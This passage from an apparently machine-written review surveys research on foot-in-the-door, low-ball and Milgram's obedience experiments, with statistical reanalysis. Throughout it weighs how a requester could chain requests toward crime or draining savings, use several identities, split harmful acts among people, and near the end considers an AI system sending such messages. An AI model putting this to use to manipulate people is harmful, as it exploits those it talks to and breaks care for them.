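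According to a related theory, cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and often relieve it by changing the belief. In the standard test, called induced compliance, researchers get people to write an essay against their own view, and either stress that writing it is voluntary or tell them to do it. If the theory is right, those who felt free to refuse should change their minds more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote.

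Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people; the 1983 experiment they modelled it on had ten people in each group. They found no significant difference between people who had a choice and people who had little. But people who wrote against their own view moved towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote on a neutral subject.

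This finding bears on foot-in-the-door only indirectly, because nobody made a larger request afterwards. It does weaken the case that a voluntary act commits people more strongly than one they felt obliged to perform, which is an important part of Cialdini's account. The broader idea that acting can change attitudes still stands. However, people who have just written out the arguments for a position may change their attitudes because they find some of those arguments convincing. That explanation doesn't apply to someone who signs a petition or carries a parcel, since neither act involves producing arguments.

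Commitment, as distinct from consistency, is how involved someone has become in a cause or task. It would explain why the small driving sign worked best in Palo Alto, where the target request continued what residents had already begun. The commitment explanation and self-perception theory both predict that a more demanding first request will work better than a trivial one, but the evidence for this is poor. Dillard and colleagues looked for this effect across the experiments and did not find it.

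A first request can increase compliance with a later one even when people spend only a few seconds on it and fail. Dolinski (2000) had a young man stop pedestrians and ask the way to a street that did not exist. Most thought for a moment and said they didn't know. A hundred metres on, a woman with a heavy bag asked them to watch it for a few minutes, and 58 percent agreed, compared with 34 percent of people whom the man had not stopped.

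Burger's remaining process is conformity. People can infer from a request what others do. A nearly full petition suggests that most people sign, while an empty one suggests that most don't, so conformity can reduce compliance as easily as increase it. It probably explains least about experiments in which a new person makes a different request days later, because participants have learned nothing about how others respond to the new request.

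### When the second request backfires

People who exchange favours normally take turns, so someone who has just granted a request may feel that they have done their share. They may feel pushed and resist if the same requester immediately asks for more. Burger's scheme therefore predicts that an immediate second request from the same person will reduce compliance, and that this effect will disappear if time passes or somebody else makes the second request.

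In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) first had people agree to a small request. Either the same person or a new one then made the target request, immediately or two days later. When the same person asked immediately, only 7 percent agreed, compared with 27 percent of the control group. In the other three groups, which had a delay, a new requester or both, 50 to 63 percent agreed.

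The researchers made the target request only to people who had agreed to the small one, which probably inflates the figures of 50 to 63 percent. This selection also makes the 7 percent more striking, because people who had already shown they were willing to help agreed far less often than the control group.

Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, call this a reverse foot-in-the-door effect and note that too short a delay can produce resistance. But an immediate second request can also succeed. The young woman who asked French men about odd jobs went straight on to the long survey, and her success rate at least doubled. Reingen (1978) also raised more money for a heart charity by asking students a few survey questions before requesting a donation in the same conversation. It is unclear why these results differ from the 7 percent. People may resist a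 second request less when it seems to be part of the same small task, but the questions about odd jobs were unrelated to the food survey.

The earlier meta-analyses had concluded that foot-in-the-door works whether or not the same person makes both requests. Chartrand and colleagues found that the requester's identity matters only when there is no delay between the requests, a pattern that an average over many experiments can easily hide. Someone planning a long series of requests would therefore do better to leave time between them or use several requesters. Leaving time slows the scheme down, and using several requesters means that more people have to know about it, unless one person can pose as several.

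### How long the effect lasts

The meta-analyses suggest that the change in people outlasts a single conversation, so a requester would not have to hurry from one step to the next. Dillard and colleagues found no relation between the size of the effect and the time between requests, and the 1983 and 1986 analyses also found that delay made little difference.

In the experiments Burger reviewed, the second request came at most two to three weeks after the first. The effect shows no clear sign of fading within that period, but the experiments provide almost no evidence about longer delays. Recruiting someone into crime or draining their savings may take months, and results from the first three weeks can't show whether the effect lasts that long.

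One French experiment covered a somewhat longer period. Dupré, Meineri and Guéguen (2014), in *Communication engageante appliquée au tri sélectif*, combined small requests with persuasive messages about sorting household waste. Six weeks later, people reported that they had changed how they sorted. These results were self-reported, and someone who remembers agreeing to recycle knows which answer is expected. The messages may also have had an effect of their own, and sorting waste can become a habit once it has started. A person who still recycles after six weeks has not necessarily become more willing to grant a new and larger request.

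Dolinski's idea that people consult their memory when they get a harder request suggests a way to distinguish these possibilities. If he is right, the effect should last about as long as people can recall the first favour, and a requester could revive it by reminding them. If the favour has changed how people see themselves, the effect should persist even after they have forgotten doing it.

### Longer chains of requests

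Nearly all the research described so far concerns one small request followed by one larger one. The fear that people can be led from a trivial favour to a ruinous act involves many steps, and few experiments have tested such long sequences. The simplest extension, called two-feet-in-the-door, uses two preparatory requests before the target request.

Dupré and colleagues compared one preparatory act with two, using both a weak and a more committing version. Reported recycling changed more when the act was repeated and when it was more important. An experiment with student smokers used the same design, and the target request was to stop smoking for 24 hours. Making either one or two small requests beforehand helped. A second step can therefore add to the effect, at least for acts that the person already thinks worthwhile. Most smokers know they would be better off without cigarettes, and few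 people object to recycling.

Multiplying these effects together would be a mistake. If each of five steps multiplied compliance by 1.47, Burger's risk ratio, and no step weakened the next, the five together would raise it about sevenfold (1.47^5 ≈ 6.9). If one person in 10,000 would commit some serious crime when asked outright, about seven would do so after the five steps. None of the experiments supports even this increase. Burger's ratio comes from requests that over a quarter of people would grant anyway, and the second step may well add less than the first.

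A longer series also loses people, because those who refuse an early request nearly always refuse the later one. If four out of five people accept each of five preparatory requests, and anyone who refuses drops out for good, only 33 percent will hear the target request. If 28 percent of the original group would have agreed to it without any earlier requests, 86 percent of those who remain must agree to match that figure, and the 41.5 percent found in Burger's pooled studies is impossible to reach. For ordinary requests, a long chain is therefore probably worse than a short one.

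Dropouts matter much less for very costly requests. If only one person in 10,000 would agree outright, the third who remain need to agree at a rate of three in 10,000 to produce as many agreements overall, and selection alone could account for that rate.

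## Blood donation, and agreements whose cost is raised afterwards

Most foot-in-the-door experiments ask for a little time or money. Giving blood takes no longer than many tier 2 errands, but it also involves a needle, and many people who have never donated are afraid to. Donation centres keep lists of who came, so researchers can check whether people who promised to donate turned up.

Robert Cialdini and Karen Ascani tried the method on blood donation in 1976, asking for blood immediately after a small request. Of the people who heard the small request first, 3.2 percent actually gave blood, compared with 11 percent of the control group. Promises to donate were far more common, at about 32 percent. In groups of 60, those donation rates would mean two donors and about seven, a difference that chance could produce. The timing may also have reduced donations, since Chartrand and colleagues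 later found that an immediate second request from the same person can put people off.

### Three campus blood drives

Foss and Dempsey (1979), in *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique: A Limiting Case*, tested whether the timing was to blame. Two women visited dormitories at a small rural university and asked residents to put a Red Cross poster on their doors. Residents were then asked to give blood immediately, three days later or five days later, and the delay made no clear difference.

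In two further experiments, one by telephone at a large urban university and one in person on the rural campus, the researchers varied the first request, asking students to answer a few questions about blood donation, display a poster, or recruit four friends as donors. A few days later, a different person asked the students to donate blood. The table combines all the groups that received a first request.

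| Experiment | Promised, control | Promised, after a first request | Came to give, control | Came to give, after a first request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormitory visits, spring | 10 of 19 (52.6%) | 27 of 50 (54.0%) | 5 of 19 (26.3%) | 13 of 50 (26.0%) |
| Telephone calls | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 21 of 80 (26.3%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) |
| Dormitory visits, winter | 11 of 36 (30.6%) | 38 of 95 (40.0%) | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 19 of 95 (20.0%) |

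The telephone donation figures include 25 students whom the callers never reached a second time. They also include 36 students whom the callers had asked to recruit friends, and none of these students gave blood. Without those 36, the donation rate after a first request is 3 of 69, or 4.3 percent.

Only the winter experiment shows a sizeable gap in donations, and most of it comes from the poster group, in which 10 of 32 students gave blood. Foss and Dempsey attribute this to the larger share of previous donors in the poster group (47 percent, compared with 37 percent in the control group), but that difference is too small to explain the gap. In this experiment, 24 percent of previous donors and 8 percent of the others gave blood. At those rates, the additional previous donors would raise the poster group's donation rate by less than two percentage points, but it was 26 points higher than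 the control group's.

Chance is a better explanation, because the researchers compared nine groups with controls on two measures each, and one striking result in 18 comparisons is not rare. The volunteers could also see the posters on the doors, so they knew which students had agreed to the first request. Still, the researchers too easily dismissed the only result that supported foot-in-the-door.

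Past donation predicted who came to give blood much better than the first request did. In the spring experiment, nearly everyone in the follow-up analysis had promised to give, but 14 of the 17 previous donors came, compared with 4 of the 19 who had never given. Selection could explain this, because people who can't bear needles seldom become donors. But a first donation might also change people, by showing them that the procedure is bearable or by making them think of themselves as donors. The records can't separate these explanations, because the earlier donations weren't randomly assigned.

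### Too much to ask, or too few people asked?

Foss and Dempsey concluded that foot-in-the-door does not work for blood donation. They suggested that giving blood is too demanding for a slight change in self-image to motivate it. This is plausible, because someone who has come to feel helpful can still be afraid of needles and can find an easier way to help.

But their experiments were too small to establish it. Suppose a first request did for blood donation what it did in the studies Burger pooled, and multiplied compliance by 1.47. The telephone experiment's control rate of 3.3 percent would then rise to 4.9 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

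n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the control rate and p₂ is the rate after a first request. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.033 and p₂ = 0.049,

n = 7.84 × 0.0785 / 0.000256 ≈ 2,400.

The telephone experiment had 30 people in its control group. Even a method that doubled donations would probably have gone unnoticed.

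When the control rate is one in 10,000, the same formula gives nearly 900,000 people per group. The usual experiments therefore can't show whether a first request has an average-sized effect on acts that almost everyone refuses. For serious crimes, the lack of a positive result would be very weak evidence against an effect, even if it were ethical to run the experiment.

Combining the three experiments helps only a little. When each is compared with its own control group, the risk ratio for donating is about 1.6, or 1.3 if it includes everyone the volunteers failed to reach a second time. Both margins of error include no effect and Burger's 1.47. Promises to donate, which were more common than donations, rose by 6 or 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 18. That range excludes the 31-point rise in the Palo Alto telephone experiment but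 includes the 13-point average of later studies.

Foss and Dempsey knew that their groups were small, but argued that an effect too small for them to detect would be of no use to a blood service. If 12 percent of people give when asked directly, a method that raises the rate by a quarter adds three donors per hundred people and requires contacting everyone twice. The argument is sound for an organisation that relies on volunteers to contact people, but it doesn't apply to a requester who can send a second message with almost no effort.

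A better argument is that researchers had increased blood donation through other kinds of social influence, so people could be persuaded to give. This makes it less likely that foot-in-the-door has a large effect on blood donation that the experiments missed. It doesn't show whether the effect shrinks as the cost rises. To test that, researchers would need to make target requests of different costs to similar people in one large experiment. Comparing a blood drive with a survey about soap wouldn't isolate the effect of cost, because the two also differ in cause, setting and control rate.

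### Donor cards and later research on blood donors

Carducci and colleagues in 1989 and Girandola in 2002 both reported that a small first request made people more willing to become organ donors. Agreeing to donate organs requires very little at the time, even though it sounds like a far greater sacrifice than giving blood. A person can sign a donor card in a minute, and doctors would act on it only after the signer's death, if at all. These results fit the idea that foot-in-the-door works when little immediate sacrifice is required, but they are poor evidence that it can lead people to give up something they will miss.

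Research on blood donors has since moved towards other methods. Boult, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *The efficacy of interactive communication interventions for motivating blood donation*, reviewed 36 studies and found conflicting evidence on phone calls, educational sessions and motivational interviews, which are conversations meant to draw out a person's own reasons for giving. They judged the research to be of poor quality overall and found little on recruiting first-time donors. This gap matters because regular donors have already overcome most of the reluctance that a series of requests would need to reduce.

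It seems easier to get people to keep a promise to give blood than to get them to make one. In *Counting on Blood Donors*, Lipsitz, Kallmeyer and colleagues (1989) tested two kinds of reminder call. Some students heard only the time, the place and advice to eat beforehand. Others, who also agreed that the organisers could count on them, were more likely to attend.

Other donors can strengthen the obligation. In *Increasing Blood Donor Pledge Fulfillment* (1981), Pittman and colleagues reported that more people kept their pledge when the reminder was also addressed to two other named donors. Mentioning only that two other people would be giving at the same time helped too.

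These people had already agreed to give blood, so the studies don't show that reminders could persuade unwilling people to donate. They do suggest that a promise to do something specific gives a requester leverage that a general feeling of helpfulness may not.

### Raising the price after agreement

The low-ball technique relies on a person's promise to do something. The requester gets the promise and then reveals that the act requires more than the person was led to believe. In the standard example, a car dealer and a customer settle on a price, and the dealer then pretends to discover that the car must cost $500 more. Unlike in foot-in-the-door, the requested act stays the same and only the terms get worse.

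Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues tested the low-ball technique in 1978 by telephoning psychology students and inviting them to take part in an experiment. They told the control group at the outset that the experiment would start at 7 a.m. They told the other students the start time only after they had agreed, and then asked whether they would still come.

| When students learned about the 7 a.m. start | Agreed to come | Came |
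|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 31% | 24% (7 of 29) |
| After first agreeing | 56% | 53% (18 of 34) |

The gap between the groups was 25 percentage points for promises and 29 for attendance. In the door-in-the-face studies described earlier, the average effect on behaviour was only about half the effect on promises. The low-ball effect may have persisted partly because the students confirmed their promise after learning the real start time, so it didn't come as an unpleasant surprise later. But the groups were small, so the true gap in attendance could be much narrower or wider.

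In *The low-ball compliance procedure*, Burger and Caputo (2015) pooled 19 studies, including this experiment. After a low-ball, 53.7 percent of people complied, compared with 32.6 percent of those who knew the full terms from the start. The risk ratio is 1.65 and r is 0.21, somewhat larger than the pooled figures for foot-in-the-door. Like Burger's earlier review, this one covers only published studies, so it probably overstates the effect.

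The largest effect came from a 1987 experiment in which Joule asked smokers to go without tobacco. Only 1 of 24 people in the control group complied, compared with 48 of 64 in the low-ball groups. The control rate was about as low as in some of the blood donation groups, so the result shows that a method can sometimes overcome strong initial reluctance, and that even a small experiment can detect this when it happens. However, many smokers already half want to go without tobacco.

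The low-ball technique may not need a good cause either. In 2014, Guéguen and Pascual published two experiments using what they called a "deviant" request. Low-ball raised compliance from 38 to 80 percent in one and from 27.5 to 45 percent in the other. Even these requests were for minor acts, because researchers can't ask unsuspecting members of the public to commit serious offences.

### Why a promise may survive a higher price

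Isenberg and Brauer (2014) describe commitments as acts that bind people to future behaviour. They group low-ball with foot-in-the-door as ways of using an easy preparatory act to win agreement to a more demanding request. But the two methods bind people to different things. After doing a small favour, a person may feel more helpful, but they haven't promised to give blood and can refuse while still thinking of themselves as helpful. A student who agrees to join an experiment and then learns that it starts at 7 a.m. can't refuse without going back on their word.

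Learning about the early start only after agreeing also changes the decision. Someone who knows about it at the outset weighs the whole act, while someone who has already agreed may treat attendance as settled and consider only whether the early start is a good enough reason to withdraw. This can happen without sunk costs, because the person may have spent only the few seconds it took to say yes.

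Burger and Caputo discuss three explanations. Cialdini's group argued that people become committed to the act, and found that the low-ball technique worked only when people had felt free to turn down the original request. Burger and Petty argued in 1981 that people become committed to the requester. In their experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when someone else announced the more demanding terms. If people were committed only to the act, the effect should have stayed the same.

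The remaining explanation is that people don't want to look insincere or cheap. In two experiments published in 2003, Burger and Cornelius interrupted some people before they could answer the first request, and these people were less likely to accept the worse terms than those who had said yes aloud. Concern for appearances would produce this result, but so would commitment to the act or to the requester, since agreeing aloud tends to strengthen both. Burger and Caputo think all three processes probably contribute.

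Burger and Petty's result is a problem for anyone planning a long series of requests, because low-ball, unlike foot-in-the-door, depends heavily on the same person coming back with the new terms. A requester who uses several identities to avoid provoking reactance would lose much of the obligation that makes low-ball work.

### How far the price can rise

The low-ball technique seems to work best when the price rises only a little. In 1989, Wang and colleagues asked people for a donation to the American Cancer Society, then asked those who agreed to raise it to a total of $2.

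| First amount requested | Agreed to give $2 in total |
|---|---|
| $2 (control) | 26.3% |
| $1.50 | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | 10.8% |

The additional money was for a special cancer programme, so people may have heard a new request rather than a higher price for the original one. Annoyance at being asked twice in a row may therefore partly explain the poor results for the larger increases. The groups were also small, so the apparent benefit of starting at $1.50 could be due to chance.

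Burger and Caputo found a similar pattern when they combined the five comparisons in which the price rose by at least half. After the low-ball, 27.6 percent of people complied, compared with 35.5 percent of the controls. Chance could explain that difference, but these comparisons give no sign that low-balling increased compliance. Burger and Caputo suggest that a steep rise may provoke reactance, or may make the new price look unreasonable next to the old one.

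Most of the 19 studies don't help locate the limit, because nobody can say by what percentage a 7 a.m. start, for example, makes an experiment more demanding. The smokers' experiment also shows that a request nearly everyone in the control group finds unattractive can still succeed through low-balling. The figure of one half is therefore only a rough guide, based on a few small sums of money and sets of questions.

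If it holds more widely, low-balling would be a slow way to reach the higher tiers. If a requester could increase the demand by a third each time without losing the benefit, it would take 16 increases to reach a hundred times the original demand (1.33^16 ≈ 100). The studies that Burger and Caputo pooled tested only one increase, and a person who had already accepted several would have good reason to expect another.

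The sacrifices in these experiments were also all small. People lost some sleep, gave a dollar or two, or went without tobacco for a while. Giving blood was one of the more demanding acts, and a healthy donor soon recovers from it. No participant risked their savings, job or freedom. The embarrassment of breaking a promise may be enough to get someone out of bed for a 7 a.m. appointment, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a promise that could lead to prison.

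## Milgram's shock experiments, with and without the gradual steps

In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, had people give another person what seemed to be electric shocks, a far more serious act than anything in the low-ball experiments. In the best-known versions, most of them continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The shocks began at a barely noticeable level and rose in small, equal steps, so some psychologists have interpreted the experiments as foot-in-the-door repeated many times.

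### Thirty switches

Milgram's first report, *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), describes 40 men aged 20 to 50 who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each received $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever happened. At the laboratory, each man met an accountant who worked for Milgram and posed as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter, in a grey coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist.

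The teacher sat at a generator with 30 switches, which went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels under them ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and moved up one switch after each wrong answer. The learner received no shocks, but each teacher had felt a real 45-volt sample shock.

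If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set phrases to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He ended the session if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

In this version the learner made no protest until the 300-volt shock, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

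| Last shock given | Participants |
|---|---|
| Below 300 volts | 0 |
| 300 volts | 5 |
| 315 volts | 4 |
| 330 volts | 2 |
| 345, 360 and 375 volts | 1 at each level |
| 450 volts | 26 |

Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) went on to the highest shock level. Milgram had described the procedure to 14 psychology students, who on average expected 1.2 percent of participants to go that far. Many participants sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh as they continued.

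Giving the shocks is hard to place on the scale of compliance tiers because the apparent victim was someone else. If the shocks had been real, a participant might have killed a man and gone to prison. But the experimenter said the shocks caused no permanent damage, and a participant who trusted him would have seen little risk to himself. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how far people will go in hurting others than of what they will sacrifice.

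Expecting to be shocked in return seems to make little difference to whether people obey. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) told half of their 40 Polish participants that they would later swap places with the learner. Of these, 18 of 20 gave every shock up to 150 volts, where the experiment ended, as did 17 of the 20 who expected no swap. In an earlier experiment at the University of Wyoming, 7 of 48 students refused when they expected to be shocked in return, and 11 of 48 refused when they did not. Groups this small could miss a modest effect, but most participants obeyed even when they expected to be shocked themselves.

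### Gilbert's argument

In 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert proposed that the gradual series of shocks helped produce the obedience. A 15-volt shock does little more than signal the learner's mistake, so the participant agrees to give shocks before knowing what that will involve. After that, each shock is only slightly stronger than the last, and no step stands out as the place to stop. Someone who refuses to give 150 volts has to explain, at least to himself, why 135 was acceptable.

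Grzyb and Dolinski call this "multiple foot-in-the-door" and extend it to Nazi Germany. They suggest that people who had painted a Star of David on a Jewish shop window were easier to persuade to throw a stone through it, and later to take part in murder. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because they don't trace individuals from one act to the next. The same sequence could also occur if the people most hostile to Jews kept agreeing.

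Milgram's participants had even more preparation than the 30 switches provided. Before the main test, each worked through a practice list that required seven shocks, up to 105 volts, and then started again at 15 volts. Anyone who reached 450 volts had given 37 shocks.

Ordinary foot-in-the-door does not fit Milgram's procedure well, though. Chartrand and colleagues found that an immediate second request from the same person can backfire. Milgram's experimenter asked for one shock after another in a single session, which should have provoked much reactance.

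Participants may instead have seen the whole series as one task they had already agreed to. If so, the low-ball technique is the closer comparison, since the learner's protests made the terms worse after the participant had agreed. Milgram also thought the original agreement mattered, because both men had volunteered and breaking off meant going back on a promise to help.

### Asking for a strong shock straight away

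To test Gilbert's argument, an experimenter has to ask some people to give a strong shock without giving weaker ones first. Milgram never did this, so there is no control rate for the 450-volt shock.

Milgram ran a version that kept the switches but removed the orders, so participants could choose any switch after each mistake. Gibson (2019), in *The Obedience Experiments*, calls this probably the closest thing Milgram had to a genuine control group. Only 1 person in 40 gave 450 volts, and 95 percent stayed below 150 volts. Few people moved up to severe shocks when nobody told them to, even though the steps were small. This version doesn't show whether orders work better when they come in small steps.

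In "One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks" (2016) and a later book chapter, Dolinski and Grzyb examined whether the gradual steps mattered. They asked people to give a strong shock at once. If far fewer people obeyed than reached the same voltage gradually, the steps would explain much of Milgram's results. Equal obedience would suggest that the steps were unnecessary, at least up to that voltage.

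The test did not support Gilbert's view. A year later, in the paper on revenge, Grzyb and Dolinski cited the test when they wrote that the foot-in-the-door reading "has not been demonstrated empirically yet". They also wrote that the idea still helps to explain how totalitarian movements grow, which is more than the evidence supports.

However, a test of this kind can easily miss a real effect. For ethical reasons, researchers now generally stop at 150 volts, and in the Polish experiments nearly 90 percent of people reach that level through gradual steps. With 40 people in each group, the rate for an immediate request would have to fall to about 72 percent for the difference to be statistically significant. If the steps added 13 percentage points, the average effect in Burger's pool of foot-in-the-door studies, an experiment of that size would probably not detect it.

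Leaving out the weaker shocks also changes what the participant hears. In the Polish procedure, the learner grunts at the first three shocks and then cries out in pain, more loudly each time. Someone who starts at 150 volts has heard none of this and so has less reason to refuse, which could offset any real increase in obedience from the gradual steps. But 150 volts for a single forgotten syllable looks excessive, which might lead people to refuse for reasons unrelated to foot-in-the-door.

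The largest gap in the evidence is at the top of the scale, where Gilbert's argument matters most. A test at 150 volts covers only the first third of Milgram's series. Most people may well give 150 volts on request, while hardly anyone would give 450 without having worked up to it. Ethics committees are unlikely to allow the experiment that would settle this.

### Where people stopped

The points at which people refused provide some indirect evidence. Suppose that each switch was a separate decision with the same chance of refusal. For 65 percent of people to get through 30 such decisions, the chance of continuing at each must be

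0.65^(1/30) ≈ 0.986.

At that rate, about 10 of the 40 men in the 1963 report would have refused before giving the 300-volt shock, but none did. Nine of the 14 refusals came right after the learner pounded on the wall, at 300 or 315 volts. The labels on the generator had much less influence. Of the 28 men who had given 360 volts, only one refused to go on to the first switch marked "Danger: Severe Shock".

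In most of Milgram's later versions, the learner began to cry out at 75 volts and demanded to be let out after the 150-volt shock. Dominic Packer's 2008 meta-analysis covered eight conditions, and in all of them people who refused were most likely to do so at 150 volts. The learner's growing cries of pain at other voltages did not have the same effect. Nobody in the 1963 report stopped at 150 volts, when the learner had not yet made a sound, so the demand to be released, not the voltage, almost certainly caused the refusals at 150 volts in the later versions.

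This supports part of Gilbert's argument, since all 40 men went through 20 switches when nothing interrupted the series. But the learner also hadn't complained, so the gradual increase may not have been what kept them going. Many people did stop once the learner gave them a clear reason to, even though the next step was no bigger than the one before.

Jerry Burger, who also wrote the 1999 foot-in-the-door review, used the 150-volt point to design a less harmful version of the experiment in 2009. He ended each session once the participant had shown whether they would continue after the learner's demand. Of 40 people, 28 (70 percent) were willing to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in the most similar of Milgram's conditions. Of Milgram's 33, 26 went on to 450 volts. If Burger's participants had continued at the same rate as people did in the 1960s, about 22 of the 40 would have reached 450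 volts.

Ignoring the learner's demand may commit a person to the rest of the series, because stopping later would mean admitting that they should have stopped then. It may also just separate people who care less about the learner from people who care more. Milgram's records contain some evidence of this selection. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that the people who eventually broke off were mostly those who had needed urging to continue well before they refused.

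The Polish experiments end when the participant presses the 150-volt switch, before the learner can demand to be let out. Their participants never faced the point at which people were most likely to refuse, so the high obedience rates are not comparable with Burger's 70 percent. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, publicised a 90 percent rate from one of these experiments as similar to Milgram's results, and Science in Poland reports the same figure for one in which a robot gave the orders.

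### What else could explain the obedience

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants. Of these, 323 (43.6 percent) went to 450 volts, but the rate varied widely between conditions.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The participant pressed them and heard the learner through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
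| The participant held the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the level of each shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The generator had the same 15-volt steps in every condition, so the steps can't explain these differences. They may have contributed to all the high rates, but they weren't enough on their own to produce one. The top row is the most worrying as evidence about manipulation, because it suggests that a requester could instead divide a harmful act among several people so that each does only a part that seems minor.

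Milgram explained his results by proposing that people under an authority enter an "agentic state". They stop seeing themselves as acting for their own purposes and feel that they are carrying out someone else's wishes. Gibson points out that Milgram also counted the gradual increase in shocks as one of several "binding factors" that keep a person from leaving.

The evidence for an agentic state is mixed. Afterwards, Milgram asked some participants to divide responsibility between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had refused saw themselves as mainly responsible, which fits the theory. But those who had obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves. They may have judged their responsibility differently while they were pressing the switches.

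The effects of the experimenter's phrases are also difficult to explain if participants saw themselves as instruments of an authority. Such people should respond best to a direct order, but the fourth phrase, the only real order, always led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski reply in their 2025 article that telling people they had no choice broke an earlier assurance that they could withdraw. But that assurance belongs to modern versions of the experiment. Milgram's 1963 report mentions only that participants could keep the money.

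The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think that participants continued because they identified with science and believed in the experiment's purpose. *Shock Treatment* (2015), which they wrote with Kathryn Millard, compares this with the behaviour of Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations with zeal and initiative rather than mindlessly. In Caspar's *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), participants who had obeyed orders to give shocks often said they had done it for science. This reason came up 31 times in 70, but participants may have given it partly because it was flattering.

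Other results count against the idea that people obey because they identify with science. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025) told some participants that the memory test was commercial market research. These participants obeyed as often as those who thought it was scientific. Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 people went to 450 volts. That was fewer than the 26 of 40 in the equivalent Yale version, but almost the same as the 20 of 40 when he repeated that version at Yale with different actors. A requester may therefore not need a prestigious institution or a noble cause.

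Participants may also have obeyed because refusing meant a confrontation. Milgram noticed that they dreaded seeming arrogant or rude by refusing the experimenter to his face. In 2024 the philosopher Raphaël Künstler sorted Milgram's conditions by whether participants had to clash with the experimenter to stop. An average of 54.61 percent of people went to the end in conditions where stopping required a clash, compared with 11.25 percent in the others.

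That gap is far larger than any average effect in the foot-in-the-door literature. But Künstler sorted the conditions after the results were known, and the two sets differ in other ways. For example, someone who can choose each shock doesn't need to confront the experimenter, but also has no order to obey. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to the orders themselves rather than the need for confrontation.

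If confrontation is as important as it seems, it may also explain how small steps could help. Refusing to give a 300-volt shock at the outset would be an ordinary response to an outrageous request. Refusing after twenty shocks means accusing the experimenter, who has been there throughout, of doing something wrong. On this account, the earlier steps make quitting more awkward but don't change the person's attitudes. The effect should then disappear once the requester has gone, but the lawn-sign experiment found an effect two weeks later with a different visitor.

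Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 experiment tested what happens when a participant feels responsible for the learner. They argue that "examiner" would be a better name for the "teacher" in Milgram's procedure, because the teacher never teaches anything. In their experiment, 40 people examined the learner as usual, and another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching him the syllables. Of those who only examined him, 36 (90 percent) went to 150 volts, compared with 31 (77.5 percent) of those who taught him first.

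The difference in refusals was not statistically significant. The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high among the teachers, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 9.3, so Grzyb and Dolinski are too confident in treating this as a sign of a real difference. They also found that the experimenter had to urge the teachers on more often, which is harder to explain by chance.

Foot-in-the-door would predict more obedience, not less, because the teachers had already done an extra job for the experimenter. Perhaps doing that job did make them more obedient, but they had also come to know the learner, which may have outweighed it. An earlier step could reduce later obedience if it brings someone closer to the eventual victim.

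### Orders by telephone

Two of Milgram's conditions show how people respond to a requester who isn't in the room. In both, the experimenter met the participant, explained the procedure and then left. Nine of 40 people (22.5 percent) went to 450 volts when he gave his orders by telephone, and 15 of 40 (37.5 percent) did when he left recorded instructions. The difference between these rates could be due to chance, but both are well below the 62.5 percent in the standard version.

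Across all 21 conditions, Haslam and colleagues found that 33 percent of people went to the end when the experimenter was away and 46 percent when he was present. After adjusting for other differences between the conditions, they estimated that his absence cut the odds of full obedience by about two thirds. Dolinski and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, describe participants as torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to let the experimenter down. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that their experiment with 160 people also found more obedience when the authority was close by.

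Distance also made it easier to pretend to obey. In his 1974 book, Milgram reported that some participants assured the experimenter over the telephone that they were raising the shocks while they were using the lowest switch. He could not have known this from what they told him, so someone making requests remotely would need another way to check compliance.

In another of Milgram's conditions, the experimenter was called away and left a second "teacher", really an actor, in charge of choosing the shocks. Of 20 participants, 11 went to 450 volts, compared with 4 of 20 when the actor suggested raising the shocks without any authority from the experimenter. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people are more likely to obey someone in the room if an absent authority has put that person in charge.

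An AI system sending messages would be more remote than Milgram's experimenter, whom participants had met in his laboratory, and people can ignore a message without making a scene. The 22.5 percent who obeyed by telephone are still a large share for such an extreme act, but they had volunteered, travelled to a university and watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair. These experiments don't show how many people would obey someone they had never met.

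### Whether participants believed in the shocks

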